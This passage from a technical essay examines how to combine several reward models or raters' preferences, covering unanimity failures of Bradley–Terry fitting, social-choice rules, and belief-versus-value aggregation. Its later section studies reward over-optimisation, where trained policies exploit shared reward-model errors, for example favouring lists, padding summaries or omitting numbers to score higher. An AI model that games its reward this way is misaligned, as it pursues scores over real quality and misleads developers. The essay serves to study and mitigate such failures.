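The improved reply is one point better on both criteria, so all three members rank it above the original. The last column shows a linear reward fitted to all the members' comparisons with the Bradley–Terry penalty, with the original's reward set to 0. The best fit weights each point of self-harm protection at about 0.001 and each point of fraud protection at −0.037. The fitted reward therefore ranks the original above the improved reply, which violates unanimity and favors a dominated option.

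The negative weight comes from the pairs on which the members disagree, where the split is always two to one. For a single such pair, the best-fitting gap is 0.69, which gives the majority's choice a two-thirds chance of winning. Replies 1, 2 and 3 can't all be 0.69 apart, so the best fit has two steps of similar size, 0.38 and 0.46. Self-harm protection can't produce similar steps, because it rises by 10 points from reply 1 to reply 2 and then by 70 from reply 2 to reply 3. Fraud protection falls by 10 points each time, so a negative weight on it reproduces the majority's choices very well. The fitted model therefore penalises fraud protection, although none of the members thinks it is bad.

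The unanimous pair does little to correct this. Its two replies are so similar that the penalty for ranking them wrongly is only 0.71, compared with 0.69 for a tie.

The error can be much larger on replies outside the training data. Suppose one new reply scores 60 for self-harm protection and 100 for fraud protection, and another scores 50 and 20. Every member prefers the first, but the fitted model rates the second almost 3 points higher, which corresponds to a predicted 95% chance that the second wins.

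### The general result and a correction to its proof

Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen with a whole family of penalties, including the Bradley–Terry, exponential and hinge penalties. The penalty must be either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing as the rejected response's reward rises relative to the preferred one's. It must also be possible to get a lower penalty than for a tie. Their construction goes like this:

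1. Take three responses with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A majority of voters ranks them in that order and the rest rank them in reverse. For a suitable majority, the best fit puts a positive weight on the first feature and, with the Bradley–Terry penalty, none on the second.
2. Add a near-copy of each response. Each copy loses a tiny amount ε on the first feature, and the copy of the third response also gains δε on the second, where δ is between 0 and 1.
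3. Choose the voters' weights so that all of them prefer the third response's copy to the third response itself.
4. If ε were zero, the copies would coincide with the originals. The total penalty would be four times the penalty for three responses plus a constant, so the best fit would be the same. For a small enough ε the fit barely changes, and it ranks the third response above its copy.

The published proof has a mistake in its third step. It gives the majority weights of 1 and 1, so they score the copy at (δ − 1)ε and the original at 0. When δ is below 1, the copy's score is negative, so the majority would prefer the original and there would be no unanimous preference to violate. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (October 2026) that the proof uses an incorrect value and that correcting it establishes the result. For example, weights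 of 1 and 2/δ would work because the copy then scores ε.

The example above follows a simpler construction that Hollender and Kraiczy give in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. It needs only four responses and gives no voter a negative weight, whereas the minority in the original proof puts a weight of −1 on the first feature. Hollender and Kraiczy also treat written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. If the reward model then breaks a unanimous preference, it gives a higher reward to a response that is less helpful and more toxic than another.

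Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to a limit on how large the model's weights can grow. When voters disagree about a pair, a large reward gap in either direction incurs a large penalty, because some voters ranked the two responses the other way. This keeps the weights small, and they are fitted to reduce the total penalty as much as possible. Pairs whose responses differ a lot, or differ in a way that is common among the pairs, therefore have more influence than a pair of near-identical responses that all voters rank the same way.

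### What averaging keeps and rankings lose

Averaging the members' weights avoids the problem, because a weighted sum with positive weights preserves unanimous preferences. In the four-reply example, the average weights are 7 for self-harm and 4 for fraud, so the improved reply scores 11 points higher than the original.

Rankings don't reveal the overall size of anyone's weights, though, so a developer who averages weights inferred from rankings has to decide how much each voter counts. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, scale every voter's weight vector to the same length.

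With that convention, they prove that one comparison from each voter is enough to estimate the average weights, given enough voters and a free choice of what to compare. Suppose the developer asks each voter about two responses that differ in a random direction, and records the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one. Over many random questions, the average of these directions points the same way as the voter's weights, because anything at right angles to the weights cancels out. Averaging over voters then gives the average of their weights, up to a constant factor. Pooled comparisons can therefore contain enough information to respect unanimity, even though Bradley–Terry fitting may not use it properly.

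One comparison per voter can't show how much the voters differ. Every comparison splits 50–50 if half of them have exactly the opposite weights to the other half, but also if their weights point evenly in all directions. Ge and colleagues show in the same 2026 paper that two comparisons per voter are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights. They note that preference datasets usually don't record which annotator made which choice, so a developer often can't link two comparisons to the same person.

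### Rules that use only majorities

In their 2024 paper, Ge and colleagues fit a reward model to majorities instead of individual voters, penalizing it for disagreeing with the majority on each pair regardless of the majority's size. If some set of weights reproduces every majority preference, this method finds the majority's ranking, which ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting may not. But it can still rank one response above another that every voter prefers, and they prove that any rule that uses only which response in each pair has majority support can do the same.

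The proof uses nine responses with four features. Four responses score 1 on a single feature and 0 on the rest, four score −1 on a single feature and 0 on the rest, and a compromise scores 0.2 on every feature. Majorities prefer the compromise to each of the other eight, but no set of weights can rank it first, because a response that scores 1 or −1 on the most heavily weighted feature always gets a higher total. The rule therefore has to rank at least one response above the compromise. For each of the eight, there is a group of five voters who produce the same majorities but all prefer the compromise to that response. Because these groups have the same majorities, the rule gives them all the same ranking, so it must violate unanimity for at least one of them.

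Ge and colleagues' own rule, Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, also uses the list of unanimous pairs. It first gives each response a Copeland score, the number of other responses it beats by majority, and then fills the ranking from the top. Among the responses that some set of weights can rank first, the one with the highest Copeland score takes first place. Second place goes to the highest-scoring response that can come next, and so on. At every step, only weights that rank all the unanimous pairs correctly are allowed. Such weights exist because every voter's own weights qualify.

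If every voter ranks one response above another, so does the rule. It reproduces the majority's ranking whenever some choice of weights can produce that ranking. If most voters have the same favourite, that response comes first. Moving the winner up in a voter's ranking never makes it lose.

In the four-reply example, the rule returns the ranking of the two members who care most about self-harm, and the third member's ranking has no effect. The rule can also give the same ranking for two separate groups of annotators but a different one when the developer pools them.

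Another voting method, the Kemeny rule, picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements, summed over voters. It normally respects unanimity, but Ge and colleagues show that it no longer does when the ranking must come from a linear reward. The restriction to linear rewards can therefore lead to violations of unanimity even without a convex penalty.

### More flexible models and better-balanced data

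A more flexible reward model can still fail if its flexibility is limited. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that rewards built from polynomials of any fixed degree can break unanimity. Their counterexample needs d(d + 1) + 2 responses for degree d, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters, and conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the design behind current language models.

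If the model can assign any reward to each response, and every pair appears equally often, the failure disappears. At the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Responses with more predicted wins have higher rewards, so the fitted model ranks responses by their number of wins. This is the Borda count, an 18th-century voting method, and Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues described its link to reward models in 2023. If every voter ranks response a above response b, then in each voter's ranking a beats b and everything that b beats, so a has more wins.

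In the four-reply example, the improved reply wins 5 of its 9 comparisons and the original wins 2. Reply 2 also wins 5, so it ties with the improved reply, although two of the three members prefer reply 2. The Borda count always ranks one reply above another when every member prefers it, but not always when only a majority does.

Sometimes no reward function can agree with the majority on every pair of responses. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses from best to worst, the first as a, b, c, the second as b, c, a, and the third as c, a, b. Then two-thirds of voters prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) points out that the three reward gaps (a minus b, b minus c, and c minus a) always add up to zero, so they can't all be positive, even if the model distinguishes the responses perfectly. A Bradley–Terry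 model fitted to these rankings gives all three responses the same reward and predicts a 50% chance that either response in a pair is preferred.

Changing the data can help where a more flexible model doesn't. Hollender and Kraiczy show that fitting a linear reward with a suitable convex penalty, such as Bradley–Terry's, respects unanimity under two conditions. The differences between compared responses must point equally often in every direction, and they must all have the same length. (At least two voters must also have weights that point in different directions.)

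With such balanced data, a voter's total penalty depends only on the size of the fitted weights and the angle between them and the voter's own weights. If the fitted weights reversed a unanimous preference, tilting them towards what everyone prefers would reduce their angle to every voter's weights. That would lower the total penalty, so the original weights couldn't have been the best fit.

Developers can make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference before fitting. In the four-reply example, this alone puts the improved reply back above the original. Rescaling doesn't always work, though, and balancing the directions of the differences may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Even perfectly balanced data doesn't guarantee that the fitted reward follows the majority, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should. With two groups of voters, a reward that always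 followed the majority would have to jump from one group's weights to the other's as soon as the second group passed 50%.

### How often the failure happens

These proofs are about worst cases. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing methods. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) simulated their six-response construction, with the majority's weights kept at 1 and 1 and δ set to 2 so that the preference really is unanimous. With 2,000 noisy comparisons per pair, Bradley–Terry fitting violated unanimity in all 30 runs and Leximax Copeland in none. More data made Bradley–Terry fail more often, because the fit got closer to an optimum that itself violates unanimity. But both methods ranked the same response first, so the choice between them wouldn't have mattered to a developer who only wanted the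 best of the six.

The best evidence from real preferences comes from Nasipuri and colleagues. They used data from the Habermas Machine, an experiment in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a political question. For each trial they sampled 500 of the 2,710 rankings exercises and represented each statement by 768 features from an existing language model. They then counted how many of the unanimous and majority preferences each method reversed:

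| Method | All preferences reversed | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Nasipuri and colleagues' method | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

Bradley–Terry fitting therefore reversed about one unanimous preference in 45. The paper's headline reduction of 16.12% is in percentage points and covers all preferences, most of which weren't unanimous. For unanimous preferences alone, the reduction is 1.8 points. Since the other method used the same features, most of the reversals must come from how Bradley–Terry fits the weights, not from a lack of suitable weights.

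Nasipuri and colleagues' method adds an adjustment called slack to each response's weighted sum. It removes enough majority preferences to break any cycles, then finds the smallest total slack that satisfies the remaining ones and all the unanimous preferences. Unlike Leximax Copeland, it doesn't assume that some set of weights can satisfy every unanimous preference. Suppose the only feature is how much a reply reveals about a scam, with 0 for the refusal in the opening case, 1 for the guarded reply and 2 for the full one. If everyone likes the guarded reply best, no linear reward can rank it first. Leximax Copeland then returns nothing, while slack can raise the guarded reply's score above the other two.

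A new response has no slack, so a deployed reward model can use only the weights. Minimising the slack doesn't always give the best weights. In one of the paper's examples, it gives weights that reverse four of six preferences, when other weights would reverse only two. The method in the table therefore also penalises preferences that the weights reverse when the slack is left out, and the percentages are for the weights alone.

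The comparison favours the new method in two ways. The new method is designed to reduce the reversals that the table counts, whereas Bradley–Terry fitting is designed to predict how often people choose each response. The table also counts reversals among the preferences used for fitting, so it doesn't show which method would do better on new statements. It doesn't show how often a full-sized reward model breaks unanimity either, because such a model usually also learns its features during training.

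Unanimity matters more with a few voters than with many because, as Hollender and Kraiczy note, agreement becomes less likely as the number of raters grows. The percentages in the table imply that about a quarter of the preferences were unanimous among five people. A developer combining three or four reward models can expect them to agree on many pairs, and a fitted model that reverses those pairs is hard to defend.

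That developer can also use the members' scores directly, which someone with only annotators' choices cannot do. Once the scores are on a suitable scale, the developer can train the new model to reproduce their average instead of the members' pooled rankings. If the members' scores are linear in the same features, as in Ge and colleagues' setting, the new model can match that average exactly, and an exact match preserves every unanimous preference.

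## What if the models disagree about facts as well as values?

Preserving every unanimous preference can be a mistake if the models agree for conflicting reasons. A harm score usually combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so two models can give the same score even if one rates the harm as likely but mild and the other rates it as unlikely but severe.

Suppose two models assess the same draft reply, and each counts a refusal as costing 0.5:

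| | Chance of self-harm | Chance of fraud | Severity of self-harm | Severity of fraud | Expected harm of answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Model 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Combination, with averaged chances and severities | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Both models refuse, because 0.8 is more than 0.5. The combination answers, because 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 is only 0.45.

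There is an argument for the combination's result. With severities of 0.5, the expected harm is 0.45 whichever model is right about the facts. A developer who accepts those severities should therefore have the system answer the request in either case. Each model refuses only because it assigns the higher probability to the harm it rates as more severe.

Economists have studied this problem for groups of people but don't discuss reward models, so applying their results to harm scores goes beyond what they claim.

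### Mongin's impossibility theorem

Harsanyi's theorem, which makes the combined score a weighted sum of the members' scores, assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Consistent Bayesian aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) drops this assumption. Each member has its own probabilities and utilities (numbers for how good each outcome is) and ranks options by expected utility. The combination must also rank options by expected utility, using a single set of probabilities and utilities, and it must respect unanimity.

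Mongin proves that if the members' views differ enough, the combination must take its probabilities or its utilities from a single member. Under the stricter form of unanimity in Harsanyi's theorem, where one member's strict preference settles the matter when nobody else objects, no combination works unless the members have the same probabilities or the same utilities.

The example shows where the trouble comes from. The combination's 0.45 is the average of four numbers:

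- 0.8, from model 1's probabilities and model 1's severities
- 0.8, from model 2's probabilities and model 2's severities
- 0.1, from model 1's probabilities and model 2's severities
- 0.1, from model 2's probabilities and model 1's severities

Across a wide enough range of choices, a combination that respects unanimity must be a weighted sum of the models' own scores, which are the first two numbers. The other two numbers mix one model's probabilities with the other's severities, so they are neither model's score. The only way to eliminate both mixed numbers is to take all the probabilities and severities from one model. If the models had the same probabilities, each mixed number would equal one of the models' own scores, and the conflict would disappear.

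### Spurious unanimity

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) argues against unanimity as a general requirement. In its example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. One camp wants the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life. The other camp values the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little more convenience.

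Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, meaning a shared preference that rests on conflicting reasons. An organisation deciding whether to fund the bridge needs reasons of its own, and the two camps' reasons conflict. Their agreement is therefore not a reason to build the bridge or to reject it.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) proposes a weaker condition. It describes two men who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each thinks he has at least an 85% chance of winning, so each expects to gain at least 0.1. If both thought the chances were even, each would expect to lose 2.

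Their condition requires the combination to be indifferent between two options if every member is, but only when the outcomes of those options depend on events to which all members assign the same probability. It doesn't cover the duel or the choice between answering and refusing in the first example.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that the condition holds exactly when the combination's utilities are a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities. Keeping all the weights positive takes stronger conditions. Although the condition concerns only agreed probabilities, it also determines how to combine disputed ones. The proof starts with an event that every member considers 50% likely. All members are then indifferent between a prize if the event happens and the same prize if it doesn't. The combination must be indifferent too, so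 it also gives the event a 50% chance. Gilboa and colleagues use this to show that the combination's probability for any event is a linear function of the members' probabilities for that event.

The refusal example has a precedent in a 1968 book by Howard Raiffa. As Gilboa and colleagues describe it, a group of experts may all prefer one option while their average probabilities and utilities favour another. Raiffa thought the averages were the better guide.

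### When agreement about the facts misleads

Members can also agree on a probability that an observer could tell is wrong. Mongin gives the example of an urn of mostly black balls. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks each how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them.

Someone who drew a white ball answers 10%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white, and someone who drew a black ball answers 90%. If both answer 10%, the observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even. Yet any average of their answers is 10%. If the two people heard each other's answers, they would reach the observer's conclusion themselves.

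Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, use a similar problem, called complementary ignorance, to criticise the 2004 condition. Their example is easy to adapt to moderation. Suppose three classifiers examine a message that is either a scam or one of three innocent things: a bank's warning, a passage from a novel or a training exercise. Each classifier rules out a different pair of innocent explanations, then gives the remaining one a 75% chance and the scam 25%.

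All three models rate the message as probably innocent, so even the restricted condition requires the combination to treat it as innocent. But every innocent explanation is ruled out by at least one of the models.

### Arithmetic and geometric averages

An arithmetic average of the three classifiers' probabilities gives the scam and each innocent explanation a 25% chance. A rescaled geometric average, as used earlier to combine policies, gives the scam 100%, because every innocent explanation gets a zero from at least one classifier.

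This works only if the classifiers report each explanation separately. If they report just "scam" or "innocent", the geometric average for a scam is 25% as well. The arithmetic average is 25% either way, and this stability is the main argument for it. The geometric average also gives the true explanation a probability of zero if even one classifier mistakenly does.

The main argument for geometric averaging is about new evidence. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, adds a third possibility to the duel. The first man may be stronger, the second may be stronger, or the second may have a better weapon and so win. The first man gives these 85%, 5% and 10%, and the second gives them 15%, 15% and 70%. Then both learn that there is no better weapon. With equal weights, the combined chance that the first man wins becomes:

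| Average | Combine, then update | Update, then combine |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| Geometric | 80.5% | 80.5% |

With the average utilities in Dietrich's version, the duel is better than no duel if this chance is above 80%. With arithmetic averaging, whether the duel is better therefore depends on the order of the steps. With geometric averaging, it is slightly better in either order.

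The geometric average is consistent because ruling out one possibility doesn't change the ratio between the other two, either for each man or for the average. With the arithmetic average, updating also changes how much each man counts. The first man had put the chance of there being no better weapon at 90%, and the second at 30%. Updating the average correctly therefore gives the first man three times as much weight as the second, but averaging the men's updated probabilities gives them equal weight.

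Dietrich proves that, given a continuity condition and a very weak form of unanimity, a group that updates consistently must average utilities arithmetically and probabilities geometrically. The unanimity condition applies only when the members agree on all probabilities.

### More weight for the better predictor

If every member's preferences must count even when they rest on different beliefs, the better predictor gains influence over values too. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves this for a machine that acts for two parties. He calls a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy looks better to both parties, each judging by its own beliefs. At every step, such a policy maximises

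w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂,

where w is a party's starting weight, P is the probability that the party gave to what the machine has observed so far, and E is the party's expected utility by its own beliefs. The products w × P act as the current weights, so they shift towards whichever party predicted the observations better.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 27, compared with 20 for an even split. Fixed weights on their values can't produce this policy. The weights have to change with the sensor reading, and if they start equal, a red reading makes Alice's weight nine times Bob's.

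The bet looks better to both parties, but it always produces a total utility of 30, while splitting the cake produces 40. If red and green readings are equally common, each party gets 15 on average from the bet instead of 20 from splitting the cake. The bet is then Pareto optimal according to the parties' beliefs, even though splitting the cake actually dominates it.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, question gains of this kind. They argue that tastes can't be wrong, but that when people trade because their beliefs conflict, at least one of them may be mistaken. They would count a unanimous preference only if some shared set of beliefs could justify it for everyone. The cake bet fails this test because it suits Alice only if the chance of red is above two-thirds, and Bob only if that chance is below one-third.

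Critch calls the shift in weight "a little counterintuitive" and notes that many people regard mixing facts and values this way as an error. The shift could be hard to defend for harm scores. Suppose a model that scores only fraud gives each of ten observations a 60% chance, while a model that scores only self-harm gives each 50%. If they start with equal weights, the fraud model ends up with 86% of the weight, even though self-harm is as bad as it was before. A developer might reasonably trust the fraud model's probabilities more without adopting its ratings of how severe each harm is.

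### Finished scores or separate estimates

In the refusal example, a developer who averages the two finished scores gets 0.8 and refuses. This preserves unanimity and uses each model's probability only for the harm that model gives weight to, which is sensible if the models are specialists. If model 1 is more accurate on self-harm and model 2 on fraud, the best estimate is 0.8 for both harms, and refusing is right even with severities of 0.5. The 2013 test also supports refusing here. One reply can cause both harms, so each model can be right about its own harm, whereas the two duellists can't both win.

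A specialist may also give the other harm a severity of zero only because nobody trained it to consider that harm. Averaging in the zero would then wrongly halve the severity. If both harms have a severity of 1, the expected harm is 0.9 even with the averaged probabilities, so the combined model refuses.

If the models aren't specialists, averaging finished scores can lead to a dominated result. Suppose the developer also has an equal number of other replies, for which both models correctly give each harm a 48% chance. The average finished score is 0.8 for the disputed replies and 0.48 for the others, so the developer refuses the disputed replies and allows the others. But if each model is right about half of the disputed replies, those replies would cause each harm only 45% of the time. Allowing them and refusing the others would reduce both harms without adding refusals. Both models score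 this change as worse, so here the developer has to go against their shared ranking to be Pareto efficient on the actual harms.

Most reward models don't provide enough information to estimate the probability and severity of a harm separately. A single low reward could mean that a harm is likely or that it is severe. The developer needs a calibrated probability for each harm and an explicit set of severities, as in SafetyAnalyst's formula.

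Pivato and Tchouante argue that one theorem need not settle both what to believe, which is a question about evidence, and how to weigh people's interests, which is an ethical question. Their unanimity condition applies only to gambles on events whose probabilities are nearly the same for everyone, even people with very different beliefs, such as the value of a distant decimal digit of some measurement. The condition makes the combined utilities a weighted sum but does not determine the probabilities. Pivato (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, gets a similar result by counting only preferences that stay stable as evidence accumulates. A developer who follows this approach could choose the probabilities by testing them on labelled cases and set the severities by consulting the people affected.

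Some economists would rather keep full unanimity. In a 2022 working version of their paper, Pivato and Tchouante cite Duffie and Sprumont as examples, and note that the group then no longer maximises expected utility.

As a compromise, Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, propose averaging the members' finished scores with a score built from separate probabilities and utilities. In the refusal example, these two parts are 0.8 and 0.45, respectively, so the combined score favors refusal if the finished scores get more than one-seventh of the weight.

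## Do combined rewards hold up when a model is trained against them?

A combination can be Pareto efficient on its members' scores and still choose a reply that is dominated in fact, because the scores are only estimates of real harm. Imagine two reward models, both trained on the choices of annotators who liked neat lists:

| Reply | Self-harm score | Fraud score | Real protection against self-harm | Real protection against fraud |
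|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| List of stock phrases | 9 | 8 | 5 | 6 |

The list dominates on the scores and the plain advice dominates in fact, so any rule that respects unanimity picks the worse reply.

Errors like this matter more when a developer trains a policy against the combined score, because training pushes the policy towards high-scoring replies, including those that score well by mistake. If the score keeps rising while real quality falls, the developer has over-optimised. This can happen even when the reward model fits its preference data well. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the reward model also has to be reliable in the parts of the output space that optimisation will reach.

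Random error in the reward score doesn't by itself make quality fall. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, picking the top-scoring reply from a larger set still improves quality, on average by half as much as it raises the score. Quality falls only if errors are unusually large among the top-scoring replies, or if they grow as training moves the policy away from the replies that the reward models learned from.

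### The first ensemble experiments

Leo Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, which is more expensive to collect. The gold model labels pairs of responses, smaller reward models learn from those labels, and the gold model then scores the outputs of a policy trained against the smaller models.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used this method to test ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They compared three rules for combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalises responses that the members disagree about. They deliberately made a quarter of the training labels wrong. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, the gold score eventually fell under the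 mean but not under the other two rules. In reinforcement learning, those two rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the policy noticeably worse.

Using the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models protects the developer as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found cases where every member does. The study trained reward models on human preferences and compared an ensemble whose members all started from the same pretrained model with one whose members each had their own pretraining run. The separately pretrained members were more diverse, and their ensemble worked better. On a summarisation task, the summaries chosen by its mean score beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the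 ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. The mean usually did about as well as any other rule for combining scores, and the minimum did worse overall.

But some errors persisted even in the diverse ensembles. Lists made up about 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data, but about half of the policy's answers after training. Training for summary quality doubled the length of the summaries. Training for factual accuracy produced shorter summaries that left out numbers, presumably because a summary with less information contains fewer mistakes. All the ensemble members rewarded these changes, so a cautious rule had no disagreement to penalise.

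Also in 2023, Ted Moskovitz and colleagues combined several rule-based rewards and treated over-optimisation as a constraint. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the method as finding a reward's "proxy point", beyond which a higher score no longer means better quality, and training the policy only up to that point. The resulting policy is not efficient on the scores, because another policy can push every score higher. Any strictly increasing rule prefers that other policy, so past the proxy point the efficiency guarantee favours higher scores that no longer mean better quality.

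### Errors that members share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can help. If each of J members has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the error in the mean score has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five members reduces the typical error by 23%, and averaging any number reduces it by at most 29%. Averaging doesn't remove the error that the members share, and a policy can exploit it.

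The developer also cannot detect the shared part of the error from the scores. If every member overrates lists by 2 points, the scores are the same as if lists really were 2 points better. Detecting the error requires outside evidence of quality, such as human judgement or a checkable answer.

Their small test with real models used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. A weak model that solved only 3% of problems per attempt wrote the answers. At least one of the 32 answers was right for about 37% of the problems, but choosing by mean score found a right answer for only 10%. The minimum and two other rules each reached 10.8%, which is one more problem out of 120 and too small a difference to favor them over the mean. The best single reward model reached 7.5%, so combining helped a little.

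Recent work suggests that error correlations between language models are high. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models are more likely to make the same mistake if they are both accurate, or if they share a developer or a base architecture. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlations for current models acting as judges, which had to say which of two responses was better. These are the results on 300 pairs from a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF:

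| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 65% | 0.29 | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Those three plus three Gemini models | 68% | 0.41 | 2.0 | 67.3% |
| All eleven | 67% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 71.3% |

The fourth column gives the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's. GPT, Claude and Grok come from three different companies, but together they are equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, and their majority vote was less accurate than they were individually, on average. Adding the small models improved the vote because they made different mistakes. On RewardBench, a general benchmark, the three were right 92% of the time individually and 93.3% by vote, and adding more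 judges made the vote less accurate.

Some of this correlation may come from wrong labels. When a label is wrong, every judge that gets the pair right appears to make the same mistake. If 4% of labels were wrong and each judge misjudged another 4% of pairs, the judges would appear to be about 92% accurate with an error correlation of 0.46, even if their real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed their estimate for the small models. But those models make so many mistakes that a few bad labels have little effect, and the effect would be larger for judges that are right 92% of the time.

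Using a different kind of grader may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster "decision models" and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. It lists shared training and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, but could not determine which was responsible.

Another approach accounts for uncertainty about the reward during training. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against every reward that is sufficiently correlated with the true one. These rewards can include errors that no model in an ensemble makes.

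### When one objective falls while the others rise

Over-optimisation hides in the gap between scores and reality. A second problem is visible in the scores themselves: training on a combined reward can improve some objectives while another gets worse. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, compared nine ways of combining objectives to see how common this is. Five of them combine rewards:

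- fixed weights
- a Lagrangian method, like the one in Safe RLHF
- a smoothed version of the Chebyshev rule
- dynamic reward weighting
- PAMA, which looks for a balance between the rewards at each step

The other four (MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO) combine gradients, the directions in which each objective would push the model's parameters.

In the main experiment, Lu and Jiang trained three small models to solve mathematics problems, with rewards for correct, short and clear answers. They counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell well below its peak while another improved. They tested the nine methods and their own remedy in 30 runs, and 19 showed interference. Accuracy fell in all 19. Eighteen of the 19 used one of two Qwen2.5 models. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, only fixed weights caused interference.

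Other tasks gave similar results. With fixed weights and a reward for brevity, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 57% to 42% while the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. Summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. They became more faithful to the source but covered almost none of it.

Training on several rewards at once caused most of the loss in accuracy. When Lu and Jiang trained one of the Qwen2.5 models for accuracy alone, it reached 53.5% accuracy, compared with 35.9% when they trained it on all three rewards with fixed weights. But trading accuracy for brevity isn't inefficient in itself. A developer who weights the two equally has asked for that trade whenever the gain in brevity is larger than the loss in accuracy.

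Lu and Jiang explain the falls with a covariance law. A small training step multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηs), where s is the combined score and η the step size, and rescales. For small η this is close to multiplying by 1 + η(s − average s), so the average of any reward r changes by about

η × Cov(r, s).

An objective therefore improves if responses with a high combined score also tend to score well on it. When the combined score s is a weighted sum, its covariance with a reward r, Cov(r, s), is the weighted sum of r's own variance and its covariances with the other rewards. Suppose accuracy has a variance of 0.04 and a covariance of −0.03 with each of two other rewards. If all three weights are 1, the covariance with the combined score is −0.02, so accuracy falls. Doubling the weight on accuracy raises the covariance to +0.02, so accuracy improves.

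The law is mathematically sound, but it doesn't explain the biggest falls. In the mathematics runs, accuracy fell from about 50% to 36%, even though its covariance with the combined score was negative on almost none of the training prompts. For the summaries, the covariance was negative on only 2% of prompts. Lu and Jiang reply that the law describes a single step. But if every step improves an objective, the steps together should improve it too. So either real training departed from the idealised step, perhaps because the model can't adjust each response's probability separately, or the test results diverged from the training results. Lu and Jiang also suggest that training can stall at solutions that favour the easy objectives, especially when the model initially gives the best response a low probability.

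The proposed remedy, COVER, raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal is below a target, and never lowers the weight. On one Qwen2.5 model, final accuracy rose from 35.8% with fixed weights to 43.5% with the highest target. But the covariance never reached that target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step until it was 74% of the total. The brevity score fell from 0.959 to 0.859, a bigger change than the gain in accuracy. A developer might well prefer this trade-off, but COVER did not beat fixed weights on every objective. It also did not prevent the problem with the summaries.

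### Changing the weights during training

The dynamic method in that comparison comes from Lu and colleagues. Their simpler version boosts the whole reward when the model extends the Pareto front. They compared it with fixed weights, using three training algorithms and three sets of weights. Judged on average accuracy, length and clarity, the simpler version dominated fixed weights in four of the nine comparisons, and neither dominated in the other five.

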